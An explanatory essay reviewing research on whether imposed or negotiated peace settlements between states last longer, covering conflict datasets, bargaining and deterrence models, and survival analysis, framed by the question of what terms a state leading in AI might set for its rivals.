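# How long peace lasts after imposed and negotiated settlements, and what this implies for terms set by an AI leader

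## What counts as an imposed settlement and what counts as lasting

Wars and armed confrontations between states can end with terms dictated by the stronger side, with terms negotiated by both sides, or, as often happens, with no agreement at all. Political scientists and historians have long asked which kind of ending keeps the peace longest, and the evidence is mixed. Statistical studies of disputes between states tend to find that dictated terms hold best. But the Treaty of Versailles, the most famous dictated peace of the twentieth century, was followed by another world war only twenty years later, and people in laboratory experiments often reject offers they think unfair even when refusal costs them money.

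The question now comes up in discussions of AI because a state or coalition with the most capable AI systems might one day be strong enough to dictate terms to its rivals. Some writers propose that such a leader bargain instead, and the case for bargaining depends partly on whether negotiated terms would last longer than imposed ones.

"Imposed" and "lasting" can each mean several things, and studies that seem to contradict each other sometimes define them differently.

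### Who sets the terms and who won

In an imposed settlement, one side dictates the terms and the other accepts them because it cannot effectively resist. In a negotiated settlement, both sides help shape the terms, whatever their relative strength. The loser often signs in either case, so the distinction depends on whether the weaker side had any real say in the terms.

Statistical work needs a third category because many confrontations end with no settlement. Much of this work relies on records of militarized interstate disputes from the Correlates of War Project, a long-running academic catalogue of conflicts. Its *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers every case from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Researchers usually split each dispute into pairs of opposing states, or dyads, and code each pair's settlement as negotiated,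 imposed, none or unclear. *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0* (Maoz, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) merges the last two codes into a single category, "stalemate", which is also the name of one of the possible military outcomes.

Negotiated endings are a minority. *Does Force or Agreement Lead to Peace?*, a research proposal funded by the US National Science Foundation, reports them for 416 pairs of states between 1816 and 2001. Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008), in *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, analysed 2,973 disputes between pairs of states over the same years. If the two counts are comparable, about one dispute in seven ended in negotiated terms. It therefore matters what a study compares imposed settlements with. The claim that peace lasts longer after an imposed settlement than after no settlement is much weaker than the claim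 that it lasts longer than after a negotiated one.

The settlement is also distinct from the military outcome, which is who won, if anyone did. A decisive victory is an outcome in which one side clearly wins, whatever terms follow. Japan won the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, including the major battles on land and at sea, but it negotiated the peace rather than dictating it. At the talks in Portsmouth in the United States, Japan dropped its demand for an indemnity when Russia refused to pay one.

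Maoz and colleagues describe the 1991 Gulf War as both a military victory for the coalition over Iraq and an imposed settlement, but these labels fit only some of the pairs of opposing states. The standard records list Jordan on Iraq's side, although Jordan took no military action. The United States, Britain and France threatened Jordan, and those disputes ended in stalemate.

Coding each pair of states separately changes the data considerably. Maoz and colleagues researched each pair by hand and compared their codes with those a computer produces by copying the code for a whole dispute to every pair in it. The two sets of settlement codes correlated at only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and at 0.22 in disputes with several states on a side. The outcome codes correlated at 0.08 and 0.02 respectively. Most disputes have one state on each side and don't have this problem, but a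 single large war can produce more than a hundred pairs.

Winning a dispute and imposing a settlement also seem to have somewhat different causes. In the hand-researched data, a larger gap in material capabilities made a win more likely than a draw, but it had no statistically significant effect on whether a dispute ended in an imposed settlement rather than none. When Quackenbush and Venteicher included both settlement and outcome in one analysis of how long peace lasted, the type of settlement mattered, with imposed settlements the most stable, but the type of outcome made no significant difference. A study that compares "victory" with "negotiated settlement" is therefore comparing an outcome with a type of settlement, and its results do not apply directly to the question of who should write the terms.

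### Degrees of coercion

Power shapes negotiated terms too, so the line between imposed and negotiated settlements is blurry. Eric Min's *Words of War*, a study of diplomacy during wars, uses the concept of a reversion outcome, the best result a negotiator can hope for if talks fail (known in business as the BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement). The side with the worse reversion outcome has a greater need for a deal. In wartime the usual alternative to a deal is more fighting, so a government that expects defeat with massive casualties bargains from a weak position, even if the talks are courteous. Min also counts ultimatums and mobilisations as diplomacy, because they pressure an opponent by threatening violence rather than using it.

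Suppose a losing government faces a demand for three provinces. If it could fight on for another year with tolerable losses, it may be able to bargain the demand down to one province. It may get only a change to the wording of the preamble if enemy troops are a day's march from the capital. The government has bargained in both cases, in a sense, but somewhere between them the settlement stops counting as negotiated.

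Researchers who code settlements have to divide this continuum into categories. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Endings (MICend) Codebook, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) lists eleven forms of ending, including no agreement, a written treaty, an exchange of letters, a speech and a unilateral decision to withdraw. A separate variable marks a "bad defeat", in which one country's leaders ask for an agreement to end the conflict. Researchers can therefore distinguish a written treaty between rough equals from one that a beaten government asked for.

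Gibler and Miller also record whether each agreement provides for troop withdrawals, border demarcation, exchanges of territory, compensation or changes of policy. The proposal for the National Science Foundation grant that helped fund this work criticized existing tests for looking at whether the parties negotiated rather than whether they removed the contested issue from their agendas. That criticism seems fair, because two governments can negotiate at length and sign an agreement that leaves their border dispute unresolved. If such agreements fail quickly, they lower the average duration of peace after negotiated settlements without showing much about negotiation that resolves the issue.

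Outsiders can also coerce. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, studied ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001 and distinguished between diplomatic, economic and military pressure from third parties. Ceasefires under diplomatic pressure were more likely to break down, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. The results held when Pechenkina compared only the most similar ceasefires with and without pressure, which partly addresses the concern that outsiders choose particular kinds of war to intervene in. A single label such as "coerced" would hide these differences between kinds of pressure.

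### Three meanings of "durable"

A "lasting" settlement can mean that the parties do not go to war again. It can also mean that the terms stay in force, with the border where the treaty put it and the limits on arms still binding. Or it can mean that the parties accept the terms as legitimate and no longer want to undo them.

Peace can last even when a settlement has little legitimacy. Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, contrasts the peace between India and Pakistan, which has often faltered, with the peace between North and South Korea, which has held "despite ongoing tensions". The Korean armistice of 1953 passes the test of no new war but does badly on legitimacy, because for decades each government claimed to be the rightful ruler of the whole peninsula, and no peace treaty has ever replaced the armistice. Peace can also continue after the original terms lapse, as when two states peacefully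 agree to rewrite a treaty.

Statistical studies mostly count a peace as over when fighting resumes, partly because renewed fighting is much easier to date than a loss of legitimacy. Some researchers use a stricter test. The Kroc Institute's *New Book Examines Conditions for Lasting Peace* describes what Peter Wallensteen, a scholar of peace agreements, calls "quality peace", which requires respect for human dignity, physical security for all, and enough predictability for life to become normal. Wallensteen found that in wars since the end of the Cold War, negotiated settlements were more likely than victory to produce peaceful conditions.

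That finding and Quackenbush and Venteicher's could both be correct, though they appear to conflict. Wallensteen uses a stricter definition of peace, looks at a much shorter period, and compares negotiation with victory rather than with imposed terms.

### Measuring how long peace lasts

Peace duration is the time from the end of one conflict to the start of the next between the same parties, so measuring it requires rules for when a conflict ends and what counts as a new one. Under the traditional rule for dispute data, a conflict is over once six months pass without a military act, and its end date is the date of the last act. If the parties reach an agreement within those six months, the end date is the date of the agreement instead. Gibler and Miller argue that this conflates two kinds of ending, and they record the two dates separately. Researchers who count any new dispute as a failure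 of peace will find shorter durations than those who count only new wars.

The phrase "between the same parties" also matters, because peace between victor and loser can look lasting while the loser is fighting someone else. *Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* (2026) examines states that suffered the most severe defeats, such as the loss of statehood or foreign-imposed regime change, in which the victor replaces the loser's government. These defeats made renewed conflict less likely and turned the losers' later disputes away from the victor.

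Many periods of peace are still going on when the data end. The researcher then knows that peace lasted at least, say, twenty years, but not how long it will last. Statisticians call this censoring. The invented figures below show why it needs care.

| Pair of states | Settlement | Years of peace observed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Imposed | 5 | Fighting resumed |
| B | Imposed | 10 | Still at peace when the data end |
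| C | Imposed | 15 | Still at peace when the data end |
| D | Imposed | 20 | Still at peace when the data end |
| E | Negotiated | 3 | Fighting resumed |
| F | Negotiated | 7 | Fighting resumed |
| G | Negotiated | 10 | Still at peace when the data end |
| H | Negotiated | 20 | Still at peace when the data end |

Averaging only the periods of peace that had ended is misleading because it leaves out all the successes. The average would be five years for both groups, which would suggest that the type of settlement made no difference. Treating the censored cases as if peace had collapsed on the last day of the data is also wrong, because it counts five successes as failures. That method gives averages of 12.5 and 10 years.

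Survival analysis avoids both mistakes. It counts every year of observed peace as a year in which fighting could have resumed, whether or not that peace has since ended. The imposed settlements had 50 such years and one resumption, or 0.02 resumptions per year. The negotiated settlements had 40 years and two resumptions, or 0.05 per year.

These rates are simple estimates of the hazard, the risk of renewed conflict at a given moment among pairs still at peace. If $T$ is the peace duration, the hazard at time $t$ is

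$$h(t)=\lim_{\Delta\to 0}\frac{P(t\le T<t+\Delta \mid T\ge t)}{\Delta}$$

The hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by the other's. Here it is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so at any given moment the imposed settlements run 40 percent of the risk that the negotiated ones do. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. If both hazards stayed constant, the chance of peace surviving ten years would be $e^{-0.2}$, or about 82 percent, for imposed settlements and $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61 percent, for negotiated ones. (With only three resumptions in the table, nobody should conclude anything from it.)

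A single hazard ratio can hide a change in risk over time. Suppose imposed terms are very safe for fifteen years, while the loser is weak, and very risky after that. The overall ratio might still be below 1, which would badly mislead anyone who wanted the peace to last fifty years. Researchers can check for this by letting the ratio vary with time.

### Revisionism and power shifts

Revisionism is a state's effort, peaceful or violent, to overturn terms it has accepted. It can be an invasion, a diplomatic campaign to reopen a treaty, or the quiet evasion of an arms limit. Researchers who code disputes use the word more narrowly. Maoz and colleagues explain that the dispute records classify each participant as revisionist or status quo in that particular dispute. The records do not include a government that lobbies against a treaty for ten years without threatening or displaying force.

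Resentment may give a state a motive to overturn a settlement, but the state also needs the means. A power shift is a change in what each side could expect to gain by fighting, and it can come from rearmament, economic recovery, a new ally or a new weapon. It changes what Min calls the reversion outcome, while the treaty's terms stay the same. A loser that signed to avoid ruin may find twenty years later that the alternative to the treaty has become tolerable, or even attractive. If it kept the terms only out of fear, it no longer has a reason to keep them. Power shifts can also threaten negotiated settlements, since these too reflect the balance of power on the day of signing. Whether the two sides can then find new terms that both prefer to war is a central problem of bargaining theory.

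## What bargaining theory predicts when power changes

War kills people and destroys property, so two governments that fight and then agree on terms would both have done better to agree on the same terms beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) built a simple model around this observation, and much of the later work on power shifts starts from it. The model can also be used to work out which settlements should survive a change in power.

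### The bargaining range

Suppose two states dispute something they can divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. State 1, the stronger, holds a share $x$, and state 2 holds the rest. If they fight, state 1 wins everything with probability $p$ and otherwise loses everything. Fighting also causes losses of $c_1$ to state 1 and $c_2$ to state 2, in the same units as the territory. The expected value of war is therefore $p - c_1$ for state 1 and $1 - p - c_2$ for state 2.

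State 1 prefers peace when $x$ is more than $p - c_1$. State 2 prefers peace when its own share, $1 - x$, is more than $1 - p - c_2$, which is the same as saying that $x$ is less than $p + c_2$. Both sides prefer peace when

$$p - c_1 < x < p + c_2$$

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Its width is $c_1 + c_2$, the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting, so it exists whenever war costs anything. Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100, each of whom could pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

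The argument assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their countries and that the prize is divisible. Fearon does not consider either assumption very restrictive. When land is hard to divide, one state can pay the other for it, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Fearon acknowledges that nationalism has since made such trades harder.

Suppose the stronger side has just won a war and would win another with probability 0.8, and that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. The victor might dictate terms that give it 0.88 or settle for a more moderate 0.75. Both are inside the range, so at signing neither side would rather fight.

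If the victor's chance of winning falls to 0.7 after the settlement, the range moves down to 0.6–0.8. The moderate terms survive, but the dictated terms give the loser 0.12 when it could expect 0.2 from fighting, so it now has reason to overturn them. If the victor's chance rises to 0.9 instead, the range becomes 0.8–1. The dictated terms hold, but the victor has reason to overturn the moderate ones, which give it 0.75 when it could expect 0.8 from a war.

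Rearranging the inequality shows how much change in power a settlement can withstand. Terms of $x$ hold as long as $p$ stays between $x - c_2$ and $x + c_1$, which is between 0.78 and 0.98 for the dictated terms and between 0.65 and 0.85 for the moderate terms. The two intervals are equally wide, so harsh terms are not more fragile in general. But they can withstand almost no decline in the victor's power, while moderate terms can withstand a fair amount of decline and not much growth. How long a settlement lasts depends on how well its terms fit each side's later power.

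The model doesn't include who wrote the terms, so a negotiated 0.88 would be just as exposed as a dictated one. But we might expect dictated terms to be near the top of the range, because if the weaker side will accept anything better than war, a victor that can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand has an incentive to ask for nearly $p + c_2$.

### When benefits no longer match power

Terms that fall outside the bargaining range need not lead to war, because a new range always exists and the two sides could move to terms inside it. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) models when they would fail to do so.

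In this model, two states take turns proposing a new division, and either can attack instead of accepting or making a counteroffer. State 1 holds a share $q$ and would win a war with probability $p$. A state is "dissatisfied" if it would rather fight than keep the current division. Because war is costly, at most one of the two can be dissatisfied. If each side knew the other's cost of fighting, there would be no war, however unequal their power, because the satisfied state would concede just enough to keep its rival from attacking.

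Usually it doesn't know how much is enough. A larger concession is more likely to buy peace, but it leaves the satisfied state with less if it works. The best offer often carries some risk that the rival turns out to be tougher than expected and attacks. Powell worked out the size of this risk for the case in which each side thinks the other's cost could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely:

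$$\Pr(\text{war}) = |p-q| - |p-q|^2 \quad \text{if } |p-q| \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The chance of war is zero when each side's share matches its power. It grows with the gap between them and levels off at one in four once the gap reaches a half. (The ceiling of one in four comes from the assumption about costs, and other assumptions would move it.) Applied to the two settlements above, the formula gives these figures:

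| Victor's later chance of winning a war | Chance of war if the victor holds 0.88 | Chance of war if the victor holds 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 7% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 13% |

Even a small gap between a state's share and its power carries some risk in this example, because a rival's cost of fighting might be close to zero. The numbers are only illustrative, but war is least likely when shares match power, whatever the states believe about each other's costs, as long as neither likes to gamble.

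This contradicts two older theories. Balance-of-power theorists argue that peace is safest when power is evenly divided, because neither side can then demand much. Preponderance theorists argue that it is safest when one side is far stronger, because the weaker side would be foolish to fight. Both effects are real, but they work against each other. As a state grows weaker, it becomes more likely to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more. In Powell's model, two equally strong states run no risk of war if they hold equal shares, and a risk of about 14 percent if one of them holds only a third. Two very unequal states are also safe if their shares match their power.

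Statistical studies had not settled the argument between the two schools. Some found even power safer, some found preponderance safer, and one found that the answer differed between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Powell suggests the results may conflict because the studies generally did not control for how benefits were divided. Powell has no good way to measure that division either, so the theory is hard to test directly. Researchers can at least track how power has shifted since a settlement, as Suzanne Werner later did for wars between states.

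An imposed settlement after a clear victory may well start with a small gap, since the victor takes roughly what its strength could win, but the gap widens later. Powell notes that this resembles Robert Gilpin's account of history's great wars, in which a dominant state imposes an order after one war and the next war comes when power no longer fits that order.

The two governments can't just tell each other what they would accept, because each has an incentive to bluff and so neither has much reason to believe the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War, many Russians thought little of Japan's army. As Fearon explains, Japan could not correct them by announcing that its forces were good, because Russia would not have believed it. Japan also could not explain how it planned to win, because that would have made the plan less likely to work.

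### The commitment problem

Uncertainty does not explain every war. Enemies that have fought for years usually know each other's strength and determination quite well, yet some keep fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) also discusses Britain in 1939, whose leaders became more willing to fight as they learned more about what Hitler wanted. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle to a deal, better information should have led them to one.

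War is possible even when both sides have complete information, if one of them is strong now and expects to be much weaker soon. Suppose that side would win a war with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.5 from next year on, and that war would permanently destroy a fifth of what the two sides are dividing. If it fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the original value in every later year. If it waits, its rival could expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 from fighting and would accept no less, which leaves at most 0.60. The rival could hand over everything this year, but if the declining side cares enough about the future, that would not make up for its smaller share in every later year, so it attacks. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 0.6, waiting would leave it with 0.68, and it would not attack.

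The rising side would gladly promise to take less than 0.40 later, since that would save it from being attacked now. But once it had grown stronger, it would have both the power and the incentive to break the promise, and both sides know this in advance. That is the commitment problem. In general, Powell shows, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. For states that care a great deal about the future, the condition is

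$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the probability of winning and $d$ is the fraction that war destroys. If $d$ is a fifth, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. Speed matters as well as size. A slow shift gives the rising side more years in which to make large concessions before it has the strength to stop making them.

In Fearon's account, a declining state may favor war now even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not credibly have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans after it became stronger. This worry probably made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not think it caused the First World War on its own.

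Both the victor and the loser can threaten a settlement. A victor that sees a beaten enemy recovering fast may prefer to fight again while it is still stronger.

Settlements can also fail because they are too expensive to guard. Most bargaining models count the cost of war but treat the forces that prevent it as free. In Powell's model, which includes the cost of those forces, at least one side prefers war if the two sides together spend more each year defending the existing terms than a war would destroy. President Eisenhower seems to have considered this possibility in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Imposed terms that last only under permanent guard could fail for the same reason, even if the balance of power never changed.

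### Terms that change future power

Some concessions themselves change the balance of power. A loser that hands over its border fortresses or scraps its fleet will be weaker the next time the two sides bargain, and the victor may then demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns doubted that he would stop there, and Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to promise restraint may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

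A concession that weakens the loser's future bargaining power does not have to lead to war or to the loser's ruin. In Fearon (1996), *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, one state makes a demand in each period, and the other accepts or fights. Their chances in a war depend on how much territory each held in the previous period. If power changes smoothly with territory, there is no war, because the demanding state takes only as much each time as its rival would rather give up than fight over.

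In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and each slice has size

$$c_2(1-\delta)^2$$

where $\delta$ is how much the states value the next period compared with this one. Suppose a war would cost the weaker side as much as one year's use of the whole territory, and that it values next year at 90 percent of this year. It then loses 1 percent of the territory every year until it has nothing left. The peace is perfect in this case, and the terms never last longer than a year.

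When extra territory adds less to military strength, the two sides approach a stable, roughly equal division of territory from almost any starting point, but the weaker side almost disappears when extra territory adds a great deal.

War becomes possible when a small concession causes a sudden jump in power, as the loss of a mountain pass or a river line might. Both sides could be better off if the stronger one took the pass and stopped, but it cannot commit to stopping, so the weaker side may prefer to fight while it still holds the pass.

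Fearon writes about territory, but disarmament clauses raise the same problem. A state that can still fight may refuse to give up its main weapons all at once. A thoroughly defeated state has to sign, which only postpones the danger. The victor's advantage then depends partly on the disarmament clause itself. If the loser rearms quickly, power shifts by a large amount in a short time, and shifts of that kind are the most likely to cause war.

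How large the jump must be to cause war depends on who controls the bargaining, as Powell shows in a variant of this model in which war destroys a fixed fraction $d$ of the prize. If the side asked to concede sets the offers, only a jump of at least $d/(1-d)$ is sure to cause war, or 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the prize. If a dissatisfied state sets the offers, a jump of any size can be enough. A state with more bargaining power keeps more of the surplus from peace, which cushions it against a loss of power. The way terms are set therefore has some importance in this model, because a loser pushed to the edge of the range has no cushion.

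### Bargaining over the shift itself

If a coming shift in power makes war attractive, the two sides could bargain over the shift itself. Chadefaux (2011) gives this reply to the commitment problem in *Bargaining over power*. In Chadefaux's model, states negotiate over their military resources as well as territory. War never happens under complete information, however large or fast the shift would have been, because the rising state gives up enough of its future strength that it will later have no incentive to break its promises.

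States do bargain in this way. The United States and the Soviet Union banned their intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and India and Pakistan pulled troops back from their border in 2002. Chadefaux also cites the demilitarized zone in the German Rhineland after 1919, but German troops marched back in 1936, which shows a limit of the argument. Giving up power reassures a rival only if that power is hard to take back. Destroying missiles is probably harder to reverse than withdrawing troops.

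Third parties and domestic politics can also block such deals, as can the fact that many sources of power are valuable in themselves. A state can scrap cannons without becoming poorer, but it cannot give up its steel industry so easily. Chadefaux concludes that a power shift alone is not enough to explain war. Something must also have made negotiating over the shift impossible or not worthwhile.

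Another possibility is to let power shift and keep revising the terms. Kim and Morrow (1992) argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that if everyone can see a state rising, its rivals should grant its demands along the way, and grievances should not pile up. The peace would then outlast the original settlement. In the example above, a victor whose chance of winning had fallen to 0.7 could keep the peace by reducing its share from 0.88 to just under 0.8. That would still be better than the 0.6 it could expect from a war.

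If a commitment problem caused a war, meaning that one state could not trust the other's promises, it is not obvious why the two would later sign an agreement that consists of promises. Yet *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2006) counts 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 that ended short of total military victory. The paper models war as a series of battles in which either side might gain by a surprise attack. Early in the war, there is so much left to win that neither side can be trusted to stop fighting. Each battle destroys resources, until so little is left that a surprise attack is not worth the fight that would follow. The terms are then self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps them because breaking them would leave it worse off. If this model is right, some negotiated settlements last because of the destruction that came before them, and the same terms would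 have failed earlier in the war.

### What the models leave out

These models treat each state as a single calculating actor that cares about the size of its share but not how it got it. In the models, a government humiliated into accepting a share of 0.25 behaves the same as one that negotiated for 0.25. The experiments on unfair offers show that people often behave differently.

Resentment can enter the model indirectly. Fearon points out that the cost of war is measured relative to what a state thinks it could win. If a loser comes to care more about its lost provinces, its cost of war, $c_2$, falls, even if a war would kill just as many of its soldiers. If $c_2$ falls from 0.1 to 0.03 in the worked example, with the victor's chance of winning still at 0.8, the top of the range drops from 0.9 to 0.83. The dictated 0.88 is now outside the range, while the moderate 0.75 is still inside.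 The model doesn't explain why $c_2$ would fall, or whether dictated terms make it fall faster than negotiated ones, so answering those questions requires evidence from outside the model.

Domestic politics can also rule out a deal that would benefit both countries. Powell considers a ruling faction that takes most of the national income while in office and is more likely to stay there if it fights and wins. Suppose the faction gets 80 percent of the income in office and 20 percent out of it. It has a 40 percent chance of keeping power under a peaceful deal and an 80 percent chance after a victory. Each country has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the prize. The country as a whole would gain from any deal that gave it more than 40 percent of the prize, and its rival would concede up to 60 percent. The faction won't accept less than about 62 percent, so there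 is a war.

Most of the models also include only two states. A third state can guarantee a settlement that the other two could not keep on their own, which would solve the commitment problem directly. But third states can also make things worse, because a country that disarms to reassure one neighbour may tempt another to attack, and outsiders can turn a small war into a large one. Kim and Morrow note that the First World War began with Austria's declaration of war on Serbia, and argue that states would not start such wars if they could foresee who would join. A victor and a loser may therefore judge the balance of power between them correctly and still misjudge how long their settlement will last.

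## Statistical studies of disputes and wars between states

Political scientists have compared imposed and negotiated settlements since at least the 1980s, and most have found that peace lasts longer after imposed ones. One would expect the opposite if losers resented dictated terms enough to fight over them.

### Victors who keep fighting and power that shifts

*Peace by Empire?* (Maoz 1984) tested two old pieces of advice to victors. What Maoz calls "peace by empire" is to subdue the loser through decisive victory and imposed terms. "Prudence in victory" is to aim for an even outcome that leaves both sides with as few grievances as possible. In a random sample of serious disputes between 1816 and 1976, what happened after the disputes fitted peace by empire and contradicted prudence in victory.

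Even after imposing a settlement, however, victors frequently had to start new disputes to protect what they had won. A victor that sends warships every few years to enforce a treaty may go decades without a war, but the treaty is not self-enforcing, and any comparison with negotiated terms should include the cost of the warships.

Bargaining models predict that fighting is more likely to resume when the victor's power declines. Suzanne Werner tested this in *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999), using survival analysis on the peace that followed wars between states from 1816 to 1992. Werner considered three reasons why fighting might resume: the settlement left the original issues unresolved, nobody could enforce it, or a change in relative power gave one side a reason to reopen the terms. Werner found that changes in relative power mattered most.

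That result fits Powell's model, although records of armies and industry miss some changes in power, such as a new ally or a more determined government. It also suggests some caution about settlements that look successful. An imposed settlement that has held for ten years while the balance of power stayed the same has not yet faced the most important test, which is a change in that balance.

### The deterrence explanation

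In *Sowing the Seeds of Conflict* (2003), Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush gave the fullest explanation of why imposed settlements should last. They argue that an imposed settlement leaves the victor satisfied, so peace requires only that the victor deter the loser. After a negotiated settlement, each side has to deter the other, because usually neither got everything it wanted.

Mutual deterrence is hard to explain, let alone sustain. *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, a chapter on the theory that Senese and Quackenbush drew on, uses the game of Chicken to illustrate this difficulty. Two states each choose whether to hold back or challenge the other, and each ranks the possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). State A's ranking comes first in each pair.

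| | B holds back | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | Status quo (3, 3) | B wins (2, 4) |
| A challenges | A wins (4, 2) | Conflict (1, 1) |

The status quo is not an equilibrium here, because a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by challenging it. Older deterrence theory could explain a long peace only by assuming that leaders are rational when others deter them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction.

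The newer theory drops the assumption that conflict is always the worst result. A threat is credible if the state making it would rather fight than give way, and it deters if the other side would rather keep the status quo than fight. If a negotiated settlement leaves both sides wanting more, each must be able to deter the other in this way. After an imposed settlement, the victor already has what it wants, so only the loser has to be deterred.

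Suppose, as an invented example, that each deterrent threat has a 97 percent chance of holding in a given year, independently of any other. The probability that peace lasts ten years is then $0.97^{10}$, or about 74 percent, if only one side needs deterring, and $0.97^{20}$, or about 54 percent, if both do.

But a good compromise should leave each side less eager to challenge it. If the yearly risk that each side will do so fell from 3 percent to 1 percent, the negotiated peace would survive ten years with probability $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 percent. In this example, negotiation does better if each side poses less than about half the risk that a loser poses under imposed terms. Whether real negotiations reduce the risk that much is an empirical question.

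Senese and Quackenbush studied about 2,500 dispute settlements between 1816 and 1992 and found that peace lasted longer after imposed settlements than after negotiated ones. The deterrence explanation is that an imposed settlement leaves only the loser to deter, while a negotiated one leaves both sides. On average, negotiation does not seem to have reduced grievances enough to make up for this. But the explanation assumes that victors are satisfied, and Maoz's finding that they often start the next dispute raises some doubt about that. Even a satisfied victor can deter the loser only while its threat is credible, so deterrence does not protect an imposed peace against the power shifts that Werner studied.

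Imposed terms usually follow victories, so the victories themselves might be what keeps the peace. Quackenbush and Venteicher wrote their study partly to separate the two effects, because earlier researchers had found evidence for both. As the opening section described, their results pointed to the settlement, and the outcome had no significant effect. A decisive victory seems to do little to prevent the next dispute unless the winner uses it to impose terms, and later disputes between the same two states tend to be more severe. The results don't prove that outcomes have no effect, because victories and imposed settlements occur together so often that it is hard to estimate the effect of either one precisely.

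Peterson and Quackenbush (2010), in *Not All Peace Years Are Created Equal*, asked why some imposed settlements hold better than others. They looked at trade between former opponents from 1885 to 2000. Many economists and political scientists think trade keeps the peace because war would interrupt it. After imposed settlements, more trade went with longer peace. After negotiated settlements, or no settlement, trade had no overall effect on how long peace lasted.

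A state that fears losing trade is less likely to make demands, but its partner can exploit that fear and demand more. If only one side wants to change the terms, these two effects may be less likely to cancel out, which would explain why trade helped only after imposed settlements.

The detailed estimates only partly support this explanation, because the loser's dependence on trade had no significant effect of its own. The victor's dependence seems to have raised the risk of conflict when the loser barely depended on the trade, and lowered the risk when the loser depended on it heavily. Perhaps trade preserves peace mainly by restraining victors, which would at least be consistent with Maoz's finding about who starts later disputes.

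These results exclude Germany and Japan after the Second World War because both temporarily dropped out of the international system, and so out of the sample. The apparent success of imposed settlements therefore does not depend on the two most famous examples, but the data also leave out some of the most complete impositions on record. Years following imposed settlements made up only about 16 percent of the 24,623 years of peace in the full sample, which counts each pair of states separately.

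The studies from 2003, 2008 and 2010 share an author, Quackenbush, and rely on the same family of dispute records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

### What agreements add

Victors and negotiators can write many of the same provisions, and both have created demilitarized zones. Other researchers have therefore asked whether the content of an agreement affects how long peace lasts, regardless of who wrote it.

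Sceptics suspect that strong agreements don't themselves prolong peace, because governments that sign them may already intend to keep the peace and would have done so anyway. Fortna tested this on ceasefires in wars between states after 1945, controlling for factors including how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war was and the two sides' relative capabilities. Stronger agreements were still associated with longer peace. The provisions that mattered included demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees by third parties, peacekeeping and joint commissions for resolving disputes.

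Fortna argues that measures such as demilitarized zones change incentives, reduce uncertainty about intentions and help to manage accidents. A demilitarized zone does a little of each. An army has to cross the zone before it can attack, which warns the other side and removes some of the advantage of surprise. The zone also keeps patrols apart, so they are unlikely to start shooting by mistake. *Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna 2004) examines how peacekeepers produce their effects. States usually put more effort into agreements when peace looks hardest to keep, so a simple comparison of strong and weak agreements might understate what strong ones achieve.

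Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that these provisions help but argue that they are often not enough. If one side comes to believe another war would bring better terms, the agreement's penalties may not restrain it. Getting the terms right may therefore matter more than enforcing them.

Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail if they followed pressure from third parties, and they call these ceasefires "unnatural". Ceasefires lasted longer after wars with consistent battle outcomes. When one side wins most of the battles, both can see roughly what another war would produce, whereas alternating victories let each side persuade itself that the next war would go better.

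The distinction helps explain why dictated terms might last while other kinds of coercion fail. Terms that follow a string of victories usually match the balance of power, whereas an outside power that insists on an early ceasefire may stop the fighting at a line that one army expects to push back within weeks. Imposed settlements may also be stable partly because the fighting before them was one-sided, rather than because the terms were dictated.

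Pechenkina starts from similar reasoning to explain why military pressure from outsiders was associated with longer peace and diplomatic pressure with shorter peace. Any outside pressure leaves at least one side with terms that do not fully reflect what it might have won. Severe pressure also means that the unhappy side would lose more in another war, so it would rather seek changes through talks. A diplomatic reprimand leaves that side just as unhappy but adds little to what it would lose by fighting again. The effect of economic pressure is harder to isolate, because most of it coincided with diplomatic sanctions.

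Outsiders have promoted talks much more often since 1945, so recent negotiated settlements probably include more of these badly matched ceasefires than nineteenth-century ones do. That would make negotiated settlements look less durable in data that run to the present.

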